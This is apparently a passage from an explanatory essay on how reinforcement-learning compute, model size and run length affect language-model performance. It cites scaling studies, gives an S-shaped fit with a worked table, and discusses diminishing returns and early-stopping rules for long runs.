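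Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without lowering its loss, which is how o3 outscored GPT-4.5. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made answers more expensive.

It also has diminishing returns of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time training models on mathematics problems, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter network. The success rate on problems held out of training followed an S-shaped curve:

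R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cm / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R0 is the initial success rate and A is the ceiling. Cm is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The table assumes an R0 of 30 percent, a Cm of 4,000 chip-hours and a B of 1. It compares a ceiling of 61 percent, the researchers' estimate for their best method, with a hypothetical ceiling of 71 percent.

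| Chip-hours | Success rate with a 61% ceiling | Success rate with a 71% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% | 38% |
| 4,000 | 46% | 51% |
| 16,000 | 55% | 63% |
| 64,000 | 59% | 69% |
| 256,000 | 61% | 70% |

The last fourfold increase adds less than two points before rounding with either ceiling. But the model with the higher ceiling already does better after 16,000 chip-hours than the other model could with any amount of training.

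Khatri and colleagues forecast the rest of a 100,000 chip-hour run from its first half. They also found that the performance ceiling depends partly on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent, while several other popular techniques mainly changed how quickly a model approached it. A plateau in reinforcement learning may therefore come from a flaw in the method that a larger network wouldn't fix.

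Most developers may never get near the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that it usually appears only very late in training. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve. Both gave reliable forecasts in mathematics for up to twice the compute used in the fit, but were less reliable for programming and planning. Even on the straight line, each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

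Ord estimates that this multiple is large. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a 2025 essay, he used OpenAI's published charts to calculate that ten times the reinforcement learning improves scores about as much as letting the model use three times the compute when it answers. A gain like the one between GPT generations would take roughly a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. One reason is that a model learns from every token in pretraining, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

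Early reasoning models used so little reinforcement learning that developers could expand it several times over without adding much to total training compute. Khatri's group puts the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early DeepSeek reasoning model, at 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. Ten times as much would have raised total training compute by only about a third, but a further tenfold increase would have more than tripled that new total. The rapid gains of the first reasoning models are therefore a poor guide to how much compute the next gains will take, unless the methods also become more efficient.

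A larger base model appears to raise the ceiling on performance. Khatri and colleagues applied their method to a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token and has many more in total. Its estimated ceiling was substantially higher than that of the 8-billion-parameter network, and it did better on the AIME mathematics competition. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, notes that the larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

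The two networks also differed in design, so size may not explain the whole difference, and two models are too few to measure how much each doubling of size adds. Still, the result makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning is simply a substitute for size. If reinforcement learning can improve larger base models further, then size and reinforcement learning make each other more valuable, and a developer who neglects pretraining will eventually reach the limit of a small network.

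### Reasoning models of different sizes

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of size in five of the models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models, which could reason at length before answering, had to add lists of numbers, check whether brackets matched, determine whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. The researchers made each task harder by lengthening the input to as many as 500 items.

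Success fell roughly exponentially as the input grew. For addition, the characteristic length, at which success has dropped to about 37 percent of its starting level, rose from 26 numbers in the smallest model to 364 in the largest. This length grew as the parameter count to the power of 0.69, with a 95 percent interval of 0.53 to 0.85. The best estimates of the exponent for the other tasks were also between 0 and 1.

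Laber and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, which is correct for each added parameter. Under their fit, going from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters adds about 11 numbers to the list per billion parameters, and going from 3 to 6 billion adds about 9. But the return on this task grows with each doubling in size, because each doubling lengthens the list by 61 percent. The first doubling adds about 16 numbers and the second about 26. If the training text grew in proportion to the network, ten times the compute would make the list only about 2.2 times as long.

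The larger models didn't need fewer tokens to reach a correct answer. Compute per token grows with the number of parameters, so a correct answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 47 times as much compute as one of the same length from the smallest model. A company that answers billions of questions may therefore prefer a small model wherever it is good enough.

These results come from simple artificial tasks and one series of models. The largest model was built on Llama and the others on Qwen, so the models differ in more than size. They also learned to reason by imitating R1 instead of through their own reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't measure how size affects the ceilings in Khatri's experiments.

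### Longer runs

Letting a model work for longer also brings uneven returns. In the research and engineering tasks that Zheng and colleagues studied, two models with similar early scores could gain very different amounts from the remaining hours. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started at about the same level in formal mathematics, but their scores then diverged. In a group of system-optimization tasks, three of four models had made at least 91 percent of their observed gains after using 60 percent of their budget, while the fourth had made 71.5 percent.

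Zheng and colleagues used these patterns to decide when to stop a run. In replays of past runs, their rule saved about a third of the running time and lowered scores by only 2.4 percent on one benchmark and 3.3 percent on the other. The abilities associated with a high final score also differed from those associated with continued improvement, so a network that scores higher after an hour won't necessarily improve more over the next ten hours.
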